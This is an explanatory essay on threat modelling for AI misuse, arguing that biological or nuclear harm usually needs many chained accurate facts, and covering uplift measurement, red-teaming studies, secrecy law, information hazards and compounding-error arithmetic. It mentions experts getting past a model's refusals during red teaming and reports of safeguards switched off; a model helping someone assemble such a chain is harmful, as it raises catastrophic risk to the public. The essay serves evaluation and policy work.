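# Threat models for AI misuse: why serious harm takes many accurate facts, not one harmful answer

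## The claim, its source and the terms it needs

Threat modelling for AI misuse means setting out who might use an AI model to cause serious harm, what steps they would take, what help they would have and what obstacles they would face. It matters most in fields that affect national security, such as biological weapons and attacks on computer networks. A common claim in this work is that a weapon or a major attack takes many correct pieces of information, put together in the right order, so a single alarming answer from a model is weak evidence of how dangerous the model is.

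Many harmless projects have the same structure. Someone who wants to make a telescope mirror has to choose the glass, grind it to a curve, polish it, test the shape and coat the surface with a thin layer of metal. The work takes weeks, and one mistake can ruin all of it. Someone who misreads the shape test will carefully polish the glass toward the wrong curve, and the finished mirror will be shiny but won't focus. If a chatbot writes a correct, expert-sounding paragraph about polishing, nobody can tell from that paragraph whether the chatbot would help a beginner make a working mirror.

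### Anthropic's post of July 2023

An early statement of the claim appears in *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety*, a post published on 26 July 2023 by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. The post describes a trial project on biological risks. Anthropic and its outside experts began by defining threat models, which specified what kind of information is dangerous, how people combine it to create harm, and how accurate and frequent it must be to be dangerous. Anthropic wrote that to create harm, "it is often necessary to string together many pieces of accurate information", and not just to generate one output that sounds harmful.

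The word "often" allows for harms that need only one answer. Anthropic also offered the sentence as an example of what a threat model might contain. The experts brought the claim to the testing as a premise, and the testing did not set out to prove it.

The testing took more than 150 hours over six months and involved people whom Anthropic called top biosecurity experts. They used a private interface to the model without the monitoring and enforcement tools that covered the public version, and they learned how to get past its refusals. The exercise therefore measured what the model could produce, which was more than an ordinary customer could have got from it. Anthropic also built quantitative tests of the model's abilities during this work.

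The experts found that the leading models of the time could sometimes produce sophisticated, accurate, useful and detailed expert-level knowledge, though this was infrequent in most of the areas they studied. Larger models seemed more capable, and Anthropic expected access to outside tools to increase the models' capabilities further. It concluded that a model without protections could help a malicious person work faster than with the internet alone, and do things they otherwise couldn't. Both effects were probably small in 2023, but Anthropic thought they were growing fast and might become real dangers within two or three years.

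Anthropic originally used the claim that serious harm takes many pieces of information to decide what to look for and what to block, although the claim can sound like a reassurance. It reported that filters could make it harder for a person to collect the "multiple, chained-together, and expert-level pieces of information" they would need, and it had already put such filters on its public model.

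Anthropic understandably considered the details too sensitive to publish, so "frequently" has no number attached and outsiders cannot check the judgement. The post is good evidence of how one developer reasoned about the problem, but much weaker evidence of what models could do in 2023, and those models are long out of date. In March 2025, Anthropic reported in *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* that its models gave novices some help in a small experiment, but it still judged that they fell short of substantially raising national-security risk.

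Anthropic (2026) worked on the assumption that the models it released between July and October 2026 could give substantial help with known chemical or biological weapons to people with a basic technical background, though it could not say with full confidence whether any of them could. It judged that none had reached its higher level, which concerns novel weapons. For Claude Mythos 5.1, one of the most capable of these models, it rated the catastrophic risk from known weapons, with protections in place, as "low but not negligible".

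The premise remained in use for newer models. In its *Risk Report* (February 2026), Anthropic expected that making a biological weapon would take months, and that a non-expert would probably need persistent guidance through dozens of queries over weeks if not months. This restates the 2023 sentence with rough quantities, and Anthropic still called it an assumption.

### The terms

Definitions of a threat model differ slightly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes threat modelling as a process for finding an AI system's weak points and anticipating how someone could exploit or misuse the system. Meta starts from the harm instead. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the company first identifies the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent, then maps the causal pathways that could produce them. Meta's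 approach better suits the claim that serious harm takes many accurate facts, because the assessor has to ask what else must go right for the attacker. It only helps if the map is detailed, though, and the same assessment finds that Meta could have identified the individual steps of each pathway more precisely.

A usable threat model also needs facts about people and costs. For cyberattacks, *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) calls for the real-world feasibility and cost of the misuse, concrete and plausible scenarios, and the motives, incentives and capabilities of the people who might attempt it. In the mirror example, the claim "a chatbot could help someone make a mirror" would become "a beginner with a garage, a modest budget and three free months could make one if the chatbot's help gets them through the shape test".

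A threat chain is the ordered series of stages, from planning to use, that must all succeed for an attack to succeed. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) calls it a "kill chain", a military term, and compares it to an AND gate, a circuit element whose output is on only when all its inputs are on. Most of the debate concerns chains that end in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

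Uplift is how much more a person can do with a model than with the other tools already available, and the baseline is what the same person could do without the model, usually with an internet search. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, turn this into a ratio:

U = (performance of people with the model) ÷ (performance of people without it)

If 10 in 100 beginners make a working mirror using books and web searches, and 30 in 100 do so when they can also consult a chatbot, then U is 3. A value of 1 means that the model added nothing. If nobody can do the task without the model, the denominator is zero and the ratio becomes infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that case as a separate warning sign, because the model has enabled people to do something they otherwise could not.

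The ratio is easy to read and to compare across tasks, but it doesn't show how high the success rates are. U is 3 when successes rise from 1 to 3 in 1,000 and also when they rise from 10 to 30 in 100, though these are very different situations. An infinite ratio also needs careful interpretation, because in a trial with ten people per group, the unaided group might score zero through bad luck alone.

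The choice of baseline can change how dangerous a model appears, even when the model and the people tested stay the same. Vaccaro and colleagues want the unaided group to have search engines, documentation and whatever else people ordinarily use, since a group without them would do artificially badly and make the model look more dangerous than it is. The baseline can also include or exclude other AI models. The glossary by Bengio and colleagues gives internet access without AI as an example of a baseline for an uplift study, but it defines *marginal risk* as the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. A new model could therefore show high uplift over internet access alone but add almost no marginal risk, because an equally capable model is already available. Anthropic tries to address this by giving two judgements, one on the risk its systems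 add to that of other developers' systems, and the other on the risk if every developer had similar models and practices.

Much also depends on who the user is. A novice is someone with little or no training in the relevant science, but each study sets its own cutoff. Someone with the "basic technical background" in Anthropic's 2026 ratings may know much more than a novice in another group's trial.

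An evaluation is any organised test of what a model can do, or of how it behaves. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists three main methods for CBRN weapons and cyberattacks:

- automated assessments, which put fixed questions or tasks to the model;
- expert red teaming, in which specialists play the adversary and probe the model for dangerous help;
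- human uplift trials, which compare people who have the model with people who do not.

Red teaming is the oldest of these ideas, and outside AI it means adversarial testing of any system. The same paper points out that its results depend heavily on which experts take part and what resources they have. Anthropic saw in 2023 that expert probing would not be enough, and it named a comparison between a language model and a search engine, repeated for each new generation of models, as a very important next experiment. The field has since moved quickly in that direction, and *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) traces the path from qualitative demonstrations to randomized controlled trials.

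Last, a safeguard is a measure meant to prevent an AI system from causing harm. Developers train models to refuse some requests, and they add classifiers, separate programs that read a model's inputs and outputs and block some of them. Evaluators usually leave these safeguards off on purpose when they test a model's capabilities, as Anthropic's experts did in 2023. Safeguards should be on during ordinary use, but they can be missing there too. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reported an eleven-month gap in the company's protection and an August Risk Report that revised its February verdict for the worse.

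### How this differs from content moderation

In content moderation, the older way of dealing with dangerous text, an online platform checks each post against a rule and keeps it or takes it down. Applied to chatbots, this method scores each answer by itself. One of Anthropic's election tests does this with 600 single requests, 300 harmful and 300 legitimate, and the score is the share that the model handles properly. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model from October 2026, responded safely to all of the harmful requests and refused 0.33% of the legitimate ones. Scoring single answers makes sense for elections because a false message about how to vote can do its damage as soon as a voter reads it.

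Vaccaro and colleagues describe a shift from asking "Does the model ever emit dangerous content?" to asking whether the model meaningfully increases the harmful things that users can do. They find evaluators asking the first question where one might expect the second. To assess the CBRN risk of an earlier Gemini model, Google asked specialists to judge whether the model could accurately answer 50 adversarial questions. This grading is useful, but it doesn't show what a person could have done with all fifty answers. On their account, red teaming is limited in a similar way, because exercises tend to stop as soon as harmful content appears and reports rarely include a baseline. Such an exercise shows that the model will produce one harmful paragraph, but not whether anyone could act on it or could have found it in a library.

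Judging by content also causes false alarms, because much harmless science shares its vocabulary with dangerous science. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the biology blocks on its Claude Fable 5 model by about 85% to reduce false alarms, but continued to block work with both peaceful and harmful uses in fields such as virology and toxicology.

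The two approaches have been moving closer together. Anthropic's election tests now include long conversations in which a simulated user tries to wear the model down over several messages. Through the company's developer interface, Haiku 5.5 behaved appropriately throughout 99% of these conversations, compared with 93% for its predecessor. Since June 2026, Claude has also labelled conversations for possible harm immediately after responding. BusinessToday's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports that, on Claude Fable 5, this system catches 78% of the potentially harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

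A whole conversation is a better unit than a single answer, but it is still small compared with a project that takes months. Someone working through a long threat chain could spread dozens of questions over many conversations, and a label on one conversation would not show what that person had already learned, how much of that they could have found with a search engine, or what they had got wrong.

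## Harm in a single answer and harm in the combination

Some kinds of serious harm require many accurate facts, but others do not. A chatbot's answer can contribute to harm in at least four ways, and a single answer matters more in some than in others.

### Four ways an answer can contribute

A single answer can be harmful in itself. If a man asks a chatbot for a threatening message and sends it to his former partner, it harms her when she reads it, even if it contains no accurate facts. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011), which catalogues the ways true knowledge can do damage, excludes cases like this at the start. Its example is a dictator who orders an invasion. The order does terrible harm as a command, without anyone having to learn anything useful from it.

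An answer can also supply the one thing a person lacks. Someone who remembers three of the four digits of a bicycle lock's code needs only the last digit to open it, but that digit alone isn't enough for someone who remembers none of the others.

Making a telescope mirror is different again because, as in a threat chain, every one of many steps has to go right.

Facts that are harmless individually can reveal something when combined. A cake order, a village hall booking and a sister's train ticket are each unremarkable, but anyone who sees all three may guess that someone is planning a surprise party.

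Making the mirror and working out the party both depend on a combination, but a gap matters more for the mirror. A mirror maker who misses one essential step gets no mirror, so withholding one such step is enough if the maker can't get it elsewhere. A guest of honour who never hears about the train ticket can still work out the party from the cake and the hall, because the clues partly substitute for one another. The hosts therefore have to guard nearly every clue to protect the surprise. A real attack could involve both problems if the attacker first had to work out a weakness from scattered public facts and then carry out a long series of steps.

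### The argument, premise by premise

The argument for judging a model's answers together has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A serious attack is a project with many steps.
2. Each step needs correct information.
3. No single answer supplies all of that information.
4. So evaluators should judge a model by what its answers together enable people to do.

The conclusion also depends on an unstated assumption that the harm to worry about is the final attack, not the text produced along the way. This is reasonable for weapons but wrong for the threatening message, because the text itself does the harm, so the argument doesn't apply to all harmful text.

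The premise that serious harm takes many steps is partly a matter of definition, because the argument concerns only attacks difficult enough for missing knowledge to be an obstacle. People have done terrible things with little planning and no special knowledge, and a chatbot would hardly have changed what they could do. The premise is very secure for the most advanced weapons. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, a federal judge's ruling on a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb, Warren (1979) wrote that "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement" and noted that such a weapon requires a large, sophisticated industry and a group of resourceful scientists and technicians.

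A project with many steps doesn't have to succeed at the first attempt, though. Mirror makers test the surface, polish it, test it again and sometimes go back to grinding. A chain that breaks with one mistake is a good picture of a project that a person can try only once, but many projects allow some repetition.

Trial and error is a stronger objection to the premise that each step needs correct information. A person who knows none of the digits of a four-digit lock may have to try 10,000 combinations if the lock gives no sign until all four are right. If each wheel clicks when it reaches the right digit, the person needs at most ten tries per wheel, or 40 in all. The person starts with no correct information in either case, but the clicks shorten the search to a few minutes.

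The premise should therefore be that each step needs either correct information or enough informative attempts to find it. How far attempts can replace information depends on whether the person can see what went wrong, how long each attempt takes and how serious a failure would be. False feedback, such as a misread shape test, can make further attempts useless or counterproductive. An attacker also risks injury or discovery with each failure.

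The rewording also changes what counts as help. A chatbot that narrows a wheel from ten digits to two has helped, even if it never names the right one. Warren thought the hydrogen bomb article might help a country in this way, as "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys". A confident wrong answer has the opposite effect, because the person may cross off the right digit and spend weeks on the others.

The premise that no single answer supplies everything runs into the last missing piece. The value of an answer *a* to a person who already knows *K* can be written as:

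V(a, K) = P(success with K and a) − P(success with K alone)

Suppose a project needs ten pieces of information, and success is certain with all ten and impossible with fewer. For a person who has nine, the tenth raises the probability of success from 0 to 1. For a person who has two, the same answer leaves the probability at 0, since they then have only three. Real projects are never this tidy, but the example shows why an answer has no fixed level of danger. The danger also depends on what the user already knows, which someone grading the answer alone can't see. A threat model therefore has to specify who the user is and what they already know.

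Well-prepared people sometimes lack one simple idea. Warren recalled that in the late 1930s, when physicists in several countries were working on the nuclear chain reaction, a French team left an elementary idea out of its equation. The idea was so unfamiliar that no nuclear physicist noticed the omission for about a year. One sentence from someone who knew the idea could have saved that year. The premise that serious harm takes many accurate facts therefore holds for a novice, who lacks many of them, but can fail for a specialist who lacks only one.

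Long answers cause a different problem. In 2023 Anthropic contrasted many pieces of information with a single output, which was natural when chatbots mostly wrote a few paragraphs at a time. Current models can answer one request with a plan of many pages, its steps already in order, so one output can contain the many pieces. If such a plan were complete and correct, the third premise would be false as worded. Replacing "answer" with "fact" would make it true again, because no single fact supplies the whole plan, however few messages contain the facts. Evaluators therefore shouldn't measure this risk by counting messages.

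Even so, a plan in one answer is less helpful than continuing advice. The plan can fail at many steps, and a novice can't tell which one went wrong. It also can't cover everything that may happen in the workshop, such as the glass chipping or the polish coming out streaked for no obvious reason. Someone who comes back and describes each failure can get a correction.

A single answer can still be harmful when answers are judged together. One alarming answer may be the last piece somebody needs, or it may contain most of a plan. A model that correctly answers a hard question about one step is also more likely to answer questions about related steps correctly, so it makes sense to ask those too. It is less clear how far this inference extends. Anthropic found in 2023 that expert-level knowledge came up rarely in most of the areas it studied but frequently in others, which suggests that one good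 answer is better evidence about its own area than about the whole chain of steps.

The conclusion can also count against answers that look innocent. Thirty replies about ordinary workshop technique may help a harmful project more than one alarming paragraph would, and a check that judges each reply separately would pass all thirty.

### Secrets made of public facts

Governments had to deal with secrets revealed by combining harmless-looking pieces of information long before chatbots existed. *Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009), which set rules for US government secrets, allowed officials to classify a collection of individually unclassified items. Under section 1.7(e), the collection had to reveal "an additional association or relationship" that met the ordinary standards for secrecy and that the separate items did not reveal. An earlier order had the same clause, and the Federation of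 American Scientists reported that the US Navy had told its classifiers to pay more attention to such collections.

Under those ordinary standards, an official must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could cause. This is close to requiring a threat model, since the official can't just say that the facts might add up to something. But the rule covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls, so it would not apply to a chatbot's summary of public textbooks. It also fits the surprise party much better than the telescope mirror, because a good manual for mirror makers may reveal no hidden relationship. The manual is useful because it saves the reader a long search.

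Specialists in secrecy have disagreed about whether such collections should ever be secret. *Classification of Compilations of Information*, a chapter that closely follows a 1992 article, argues that they should not be when the compiler adds nothing of substance. It argues in part that releasing an unclassified item does no damage by definition, so releasing any number of them does none either. This assumes that the damage from a collection is the sum of the damage from each item. In the ten-piece project, the pieces are useful only as a full set, so the sum gives the wrong answer for the kind of harm that a threat chain describes.

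The chapter's practical argument is stronger. An adversary who can obtain every item can make the same collection, so marking the collection secret protects nothing. This leads to the chapter's "keystone principle", that officials must keep at least one key piece secret if the whole picture needs protection. The equivalent argument for AI is that a model adds little if the user could have assembled the same material from a library. But the chapter's conclusion doesn't carry over to novices, because its guidance is to assume that anyone who receives the information is highly qualified and knows everything already released. A chatbot would add little for such a reader almost by assumption.

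The chapter's distinction between two kinds of compiler applies much better to chatbots. A clerk who knows nothing about the subject can compile a table of distances between cities. Other collections, such as technical handbooks, need an expert to pick out the reliable items or comment on their accuracy. According to the chapter, the expert's additions can justify secrecy. A search engine is closer to the clerk, whereas a chatbot that selects, orders and corrects information well does much of the expert's work. Comparing a chatbot with a search engine therefore partly measures how much expert judgement the chatbot adds.

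*Classification of Compilations of Information* also recounts a puzzle in which the location of one missile silo is unclassified, but the locations of all 500 are secret. Nobody had a principled way to decide whether a list of 23 locations, or 498, should be secret. A developer faces much the same difficulty in deciding which message in a long conversation turned it from harmless to dangerous.

A 1982 court case raised the problem of people who ask for the pieces separately. A newspaper reporter wanted the Army's ratings for all 168 of its major combat units. The Army's own regulation listed a single unit's ratings as unclassified, and the trial court ordered the release of all the ratings, partly because different people could have requested them one unit at a time. The Army replied that it would have noticed such an attempt very early. An appeals court sided with the Army. The chapter attributes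 this mostly to sworn statements that the Army had always considered the ratings classified, and to the Army's immediate revision of its regulation to say so. AI developers must similarly judge whether they would notice one project spread over many requests.

### The mosaic theory and its critics

Lawyers call this general idea the mosaic theory. In 1978, a US appeals court compared foreign intelligence work to building a mosaic from "thousands of bits and pieces of seemingly innocuous information". Two Supreme Court justices later supported a version of the theory for surveillance, where long-term monitoring can reveal much more about a person than any one observation.

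Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, distinguishes between the theory as a description and as an argument. As a description, it says that insignificant facts can become significant together, which is uncontroversial. But people usually offer it as an argument for doing something, such as withholding a document, and that needs justification. The same distinction applies to the claim that building a weapon takes many accurate facts. Few would dispute it as a description, but it takes further evidence to argue from it that a particular answer was safe, or that a developer should block a particular harmless one.

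The main complaint against the mosaic theory is that officials can use it to justify almost anything. David Pozen, then a law student, criticised it in the *Yale Law Journal* in 2005. According to WNYC Studios, he argued that the theory is by nature especially prone to abuse. Just Security reported that the government increasingly invoked it after the attacks of September 2001 to resist Freedom of Information Act requests. The secrecy scholar Charles Davis told Defense Media Network that the theory is so ambiguous that the government can use it to justify withholding records.

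They have a point. Any fact might fit into some picture, so an official who doesn't have to describe the picture can withhold any fact. An AI developer could misuse the idea in the same way by blocking whole fields of ordinary biology. It could also make the opposite mistake and allow every alarming answer because each is only one piece. The remedy in both cases is to say which picture is of concern and which pieces it needs, at least to someone independent who can check.

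The mosaic cases differ from the AI case in who assembles the facts. The government feared foreign intelligence services with trained staff who could sort thousands of fragments. A chatbot's user may work alone and lack that skill, but the chatbot can do some of the sorting.

### The hydrogen bomb article

In February 1979 *The Progressive*, an American magazine, sent the Department of Energy an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland on how the hydrogen bomb works, and asked it to check the technical accuracy. The government went to court to stop publication. It argued, among other things, that it could classify public information that threatened immediate and irreparable harm when "drawn together, synthesized and collated". The defendants answered that any diligent person could already find the material.

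Warren sided with the government in March. He gave weight to the work of combining public facts, since Morland had needed the expertise to tell which information was relevant and had to ask the right questions or make the right guesses. But Warren also found that the article contained vital concepts missing from the public literature, so the case is a less pure test of combined public facts than its reputation might suggest.

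Warren also asked who could use the result. He thought the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide but could help a medium-sized nation move faster. The same pages were nearly useless in a basement but potentially serious in a country with factories and physicists, which is the difference *K* makes in the formula above. He also saw a "disparity of risk" between the two possible mistakes. Wrongly stopping the article would badly damage press freedom, while wrongly allowing it could contribute to a nuclear catastrophe that no later court could reverse.

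The injunction didn't last. Other newspapers published the secret information, the government gave up and the article appeared in November, according to Middle Tennessee State University's online account, *United States v. Progressive Inc*. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the case on 1 October in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), so it never settled whether the government may treat combined public facts as secret.

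The ruling is limited evidence about danger. Warren relied on written statements by experts, and he remarked that wise and patriotic people held diametrically opposite opinions. Nobody tested whether engineers with the article made more progress than engineers without it. The injunction also had little left to protect once other newspapers had printed the information. With most AI systems, by contrast, the company runs the chatbot itself and can change its answers the next day. It loses that control if it releases the model for anyone to download. In 2023, Anthropic suspected that, without new protections, bad actors could adapt sufficiently capable open models to draw out harmful biological abilities.

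Scientists who filed a brief in the case foresaw that the conflict would return with other technologies. They gave the example of recombinant DNA, which they thought might someday reveal means of destruction that nobody should publish, while also raising policy questions that badly needed public discussion.

### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1964, fifteen years before the *Progressive* case, the US government began testing what capable people could assemble from open sources. In the Nth Country Experiment, the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, asked young physicists with recent doctorates to produce a credible nuclear weapon design without classified information. The National Security Archive (2025), which published newly declassified records of the project, describes the outcome as a success. The laboratory had expected the work to take one year, but it took about three.

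To avoid giving hints, the managers isolated the participants and communicated with them only in writing, so that the participants couldn't learn from a surprised expression that they were on the right track.

The result supports the argument about combination. Everything the team needed was already in open literature, but finding the right material, understanding it and fitting it together took skill and time. One of the laboratory's weapons designers later placed the three participants in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates, and suggested that an arbitrary trio would not have succeeded. If the ability to select and understand the material was what was scarce, then a tool that supplies it to less able people would matter even if it never revealed a secret.

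The experiment can't show that such a tool exists. It had one small team and no comparison group. Its participants were highly trained and worked with tools that are weak by modern standards, while the worry about chatbots concerns poorly trained people with excellent tools. They also produced only a design, not a weapon. The National Security Archive still regards access to the necessary materials as the greatest barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons. Tacit knowledge is also a barrier. The same designer told officials that understanding is much harder to hand over than a set of blueprints.

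The team did have one advantage that the original bomb builders of the 1940s lacked, which was that they knew a bomb was possible.

### Information hazards

Bostrom counted that kind of knowledge as potentially dangerous in its own right. He defined an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and could cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He distinguished several forms. A *data hazard* comes from specific details, such as a weapon's blueprint. An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea, which may be all that "a suitably prepared developer" needs even without the details. An *attention hazard* comes from pointing to something already public. An adversary must search among countless ways to do harm, so drawing attention to the most promising few can save a great deal of work.

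Comparing a chatbot's answers with a library fact by fact can miss attention hazards, because a chatbot could point a user towards one option among hundreds without stating anything new. An uplift trial is more likely to detect this kind of help. Refusals can also draw attention to an idea, since Bostrom observed that an adversary who notices an attempt to conceal an idea may infer that it is valuable.

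His account also supports the view that pieces of information do harm in combination. He noted that the idea of a nuclear bomb is a hazard only when someone combines it with other beliefs about physics and technology. But he set out to catalogue the ways information can do harm and did not try to establish how common or serious each one is. An evaluator can use the catalogue to decide what to look for in a model's answers, but not as evidence that a given model is dangerous.

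Bostrom also considered only true information, which made sense for a study of knowledge. But chatbots state true and false things in the same confident tone, often within one answer. A novice following a long plan will act on both, and one false statement about an early step can make all the correct advice after it useless.

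## How errors multiply over many steps

The damage one false statement can do depends on how many steps have to go right. Suppose a telescope mirror takes *n* steps, the maker completes each with probability *p*, and success at one step doesn't change the odds at the next. The probability of a finished mirror is then:

P = p × p × … × p = pⁿ

Someone with a 90% chance of success at each of 20 steps has only a 12% chance of finishing. The table gives the chance of finishing for other values.

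| Chance at each step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 8% | 0.004% | practically zero |
| 80% | 33% | 1% | 0.001% |
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 8% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 61% |

Someone who is only modestly accurate at each step will almost never complete a long project. A person who gets each step right 60% of the time will get all 20 steps of a project right about once in 27,000 attempts. To have an even chance, they would need to get each step right 96.6% of the time, which is about one mistake in every 29 steps.

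A small gain in per-step accuracy matters more when accuracy is already high. Going from 90% to 91% per step adds three percentage points to the chance of finishing 20 steps, while going from 98% to 99% adds fifteen. A model could therefore improve for years without making a long project feasible, and then make it feasible with an improvement that looks minor on a test of single questions.

The same arithmetic makes the uplift ratio U hard to interpret. If a chatbot raises a person's chance of success at each step from 90% to 95%, U is only 1.06 for a single step but almost 3 for all 20 steps. If the chatbot raises the chance from 50% to 60%, U for all 20 steps is 38, yet the person still almost never finishes.

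Two mistakes are easy to make with this formula. One is to use a chatbot's test score as *p*, when *p* is the person's chance of completing the step. Someone can follow perfect advice and still make a mistake while polishing, or get bad advice and notice that it is wrong. The other is to divide the work into more steps without raising *p*, which can make any project look impossible. Grinding the glass could count as one step with a 90% chance of success or as ten steps with a 99% chance each, and the result is about the same. But if an assessor counts ten steps and leaves each at 90%, the chance of success drops to 35%.

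### What the simple formula leaves out

When every step is necessary, the exact chance of finishing is the product of each step's chance of success, given that all the earlier steps succeeded. The short formula applies only if those chances are all equal, which they rarely are, and a high average can hide a step at which most people fail. Suppose a mirror maker has a 99% chance of passing each of 19 steps but only a 30% chance of passing the shape test. Using the average of 95.6% in the short formula gives a 40% chance of finishing, but the true chance is 25%.

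Many errors are also harmless, so the formula should count only those serious enough to stop the project, which graders of written plans call critical failures. A mirror maker who buys the wrong brand of polish may still get a good mirror. If only one error in four is critical, a 10% error rate at each step means a 2.5% chance of critical failure, and the chance of finishing 20 steps rises from 12% to 60%.

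Errors also tend to cluster in the same people. If half of all mirror makers never failed at any step and the other half succeeded at each step 80% of the time, the average would still be 90% per step, but 51% of them would finish, because all of the first group would and about 1% of the second. An evaluator who knew only the average would predict 12%. For misuse, this means a low average success rate among novices doesn't rule out a few people who would get everything right.

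A second way of doing a step can help a great deal, especially if a person can switch to it when the first way fails. If the maker can coat the mirror by either of two independent methods, each of which has a 90% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 99%. With two such methods for every step, the chance of finishing 20 steps is 82%. With two separate 20-step plans and no way to switch between them partway, the chance of finishing is only 23%.

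Retries matter most of all. Take a person with a 60% chance at each step, who allows three independent tries at each:

chance of completing a step = 1 − 0.4³ = 0.936

chance of completing 20 steps = 0.936²⁰ ≈ 27%

Allowing five tries per step would raise the chance of success from 0.004% to 81%. A person who is wrong 40% of the time would therefore probably succeed, as long as they notice their failures and can easily try again.

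The second condition is strict. If the person notices only half of the failures and carries on after the others, three tries per step give a 0.3% chance of finishing. Even unlimited tries don't raise that chance much, because a single unnoticed failure makes the project fail. Asking a chatbot the same question many times, with no way to check the answers, therefore doesn't count as retrying. A chatbot can also help the user notice that a step has failed, and a test of its factual accuracy would miss this kind of help.

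These corrections mostly raise the chance of success, sometimes by a factor of thousands. The uncorrected formula shows why one correct answer means little, but it usually underestimates a determined person's chance of success. It overestimates that chance when one step is much harder than the rest, or when a failure injures the person or leads to discovery.

### The O-ring theory

Economists have used the same multiplication to explain differences in wealth. In *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, Kremer (1993) described production in which a mistake at any of several tasks can spoil the product. The theory is named after the O-ring, a small part in the space shuttle *Challenger*. Cold weather caused one O-ring to fail, which destroyed the shuttle even though its thousands of other parts were sound (Collins, 2013, *Kremer's O-ring theory of economic development*).

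In simplified form, the expected value of the product is its full value multiplied by the quality of every worker's performance:

expected value = full value × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

A worker who does a task perfectly has a *q* of 1. Suppose a product takes two tasks, and a town has two workers with a *q* of 0.9 and two with 0.5. Pairing workers of equal skill gives 0.81 + 0.25 = 1.06 products, while mixed pairs give 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.90. Employers therefore gain from putting careful workers together, and Kremer showed that wages and output rise steeply with skill. He found the theory consistent with large income differences between countries and with the small size of firms in poor countries. These patterns are fairly weak support, since other theories could also explain them, but the logic of the multiplication doesn't depend on them.

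Help with one step toward misuse raises the overall chance of success more for someone who is already good at the other steps. Suppose a chatbot raises the chance of success at one step of a 20-step task from 50% to 90%. For a person with a 90% chance at each of the other 19 steps, that adds about five percentage points to the chance of finishing. For a person with a 60% chance at each, it adds about 0.002 percentage points. The value of knowing the last digit of the lock depended on prior knowledge in the same way.

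Unlike a hired specialist, though, a chatbot can help with nearly every task. If it raised the weaker person's chance of success from 60% to 95% at each of the 20 steps, that person's chance of finishing would go from 0.004% to 36%. Threat modelers should therefore assess whether the AI can fill a particular gap for specialists and whether it helps novices along the whole chain.

The O-ring theory also depends on workers being poor substitutes for one another. *O-Ring Theory*, an entry on Encyclopedia.com, explains that several low-skill workers can't replace one high-skill worker. *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars* models an economy where some things are hard to replace and others are easy to replace. A problem anywhere in a chain of complementary inputs can cut output substantially, but consumers can easily swap one final good for another, so the most productive sectors count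 disproportionately. Someone choosing among several kinds of attack would be in a similar position. Every step within one plan is necessary, but the person needs only one plan to work, so an assessor who finds a single chain unlikely hasn't shown that the person would fail.

### Testing the arithmetic on AI agents

The probabilities so far have been invented, but data on AI agents allow a test. An agent is an AI model that has tools, such as a place to write and run programs, and works through a task by itself. METR, a research non-profit, gives agents software tasks and estimates how long skilled people need for the same ones. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that the agent is predicted to have a 50% chance of completing. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks rather than the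 agent's speed, and agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time. If T₅₀ is its 50% horizon, its chance of completing a task of length *t* is:

S(t) = 0.5^(t / T₅₀)

This is pⁿ again, with minutes in place of steps. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks, because it has to survive the first hour and then the second. The formula also avoids the problem of how finely to divide the work, since only the total length matters. Setting S(t) to 0.8 gives the length at which the agent succeeds 80% of the time:

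T₈₀ = (ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5) × T₅₀ ≈ 0.32 × T₅₀

By the same calculation, the 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth. Ord thought the constant rate fitted METR's data roughly as well as METR's own two-parameter curve. He took this as indirect evidence that tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

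The published horizons allow a direct check of the 0.32. The figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet come from Ord's paper, and those for o3 and GPT-5 are METR results quoted in *tdko's shortform* on a discussion forum. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. For Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, METR estimates a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, and Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the 80% horizon on METR's chart at 4 hours.

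| Agent | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% ÷ 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 0.09 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | about 4 h | at most 0.25 |

Every ratio is below 0.32. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), likewise found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

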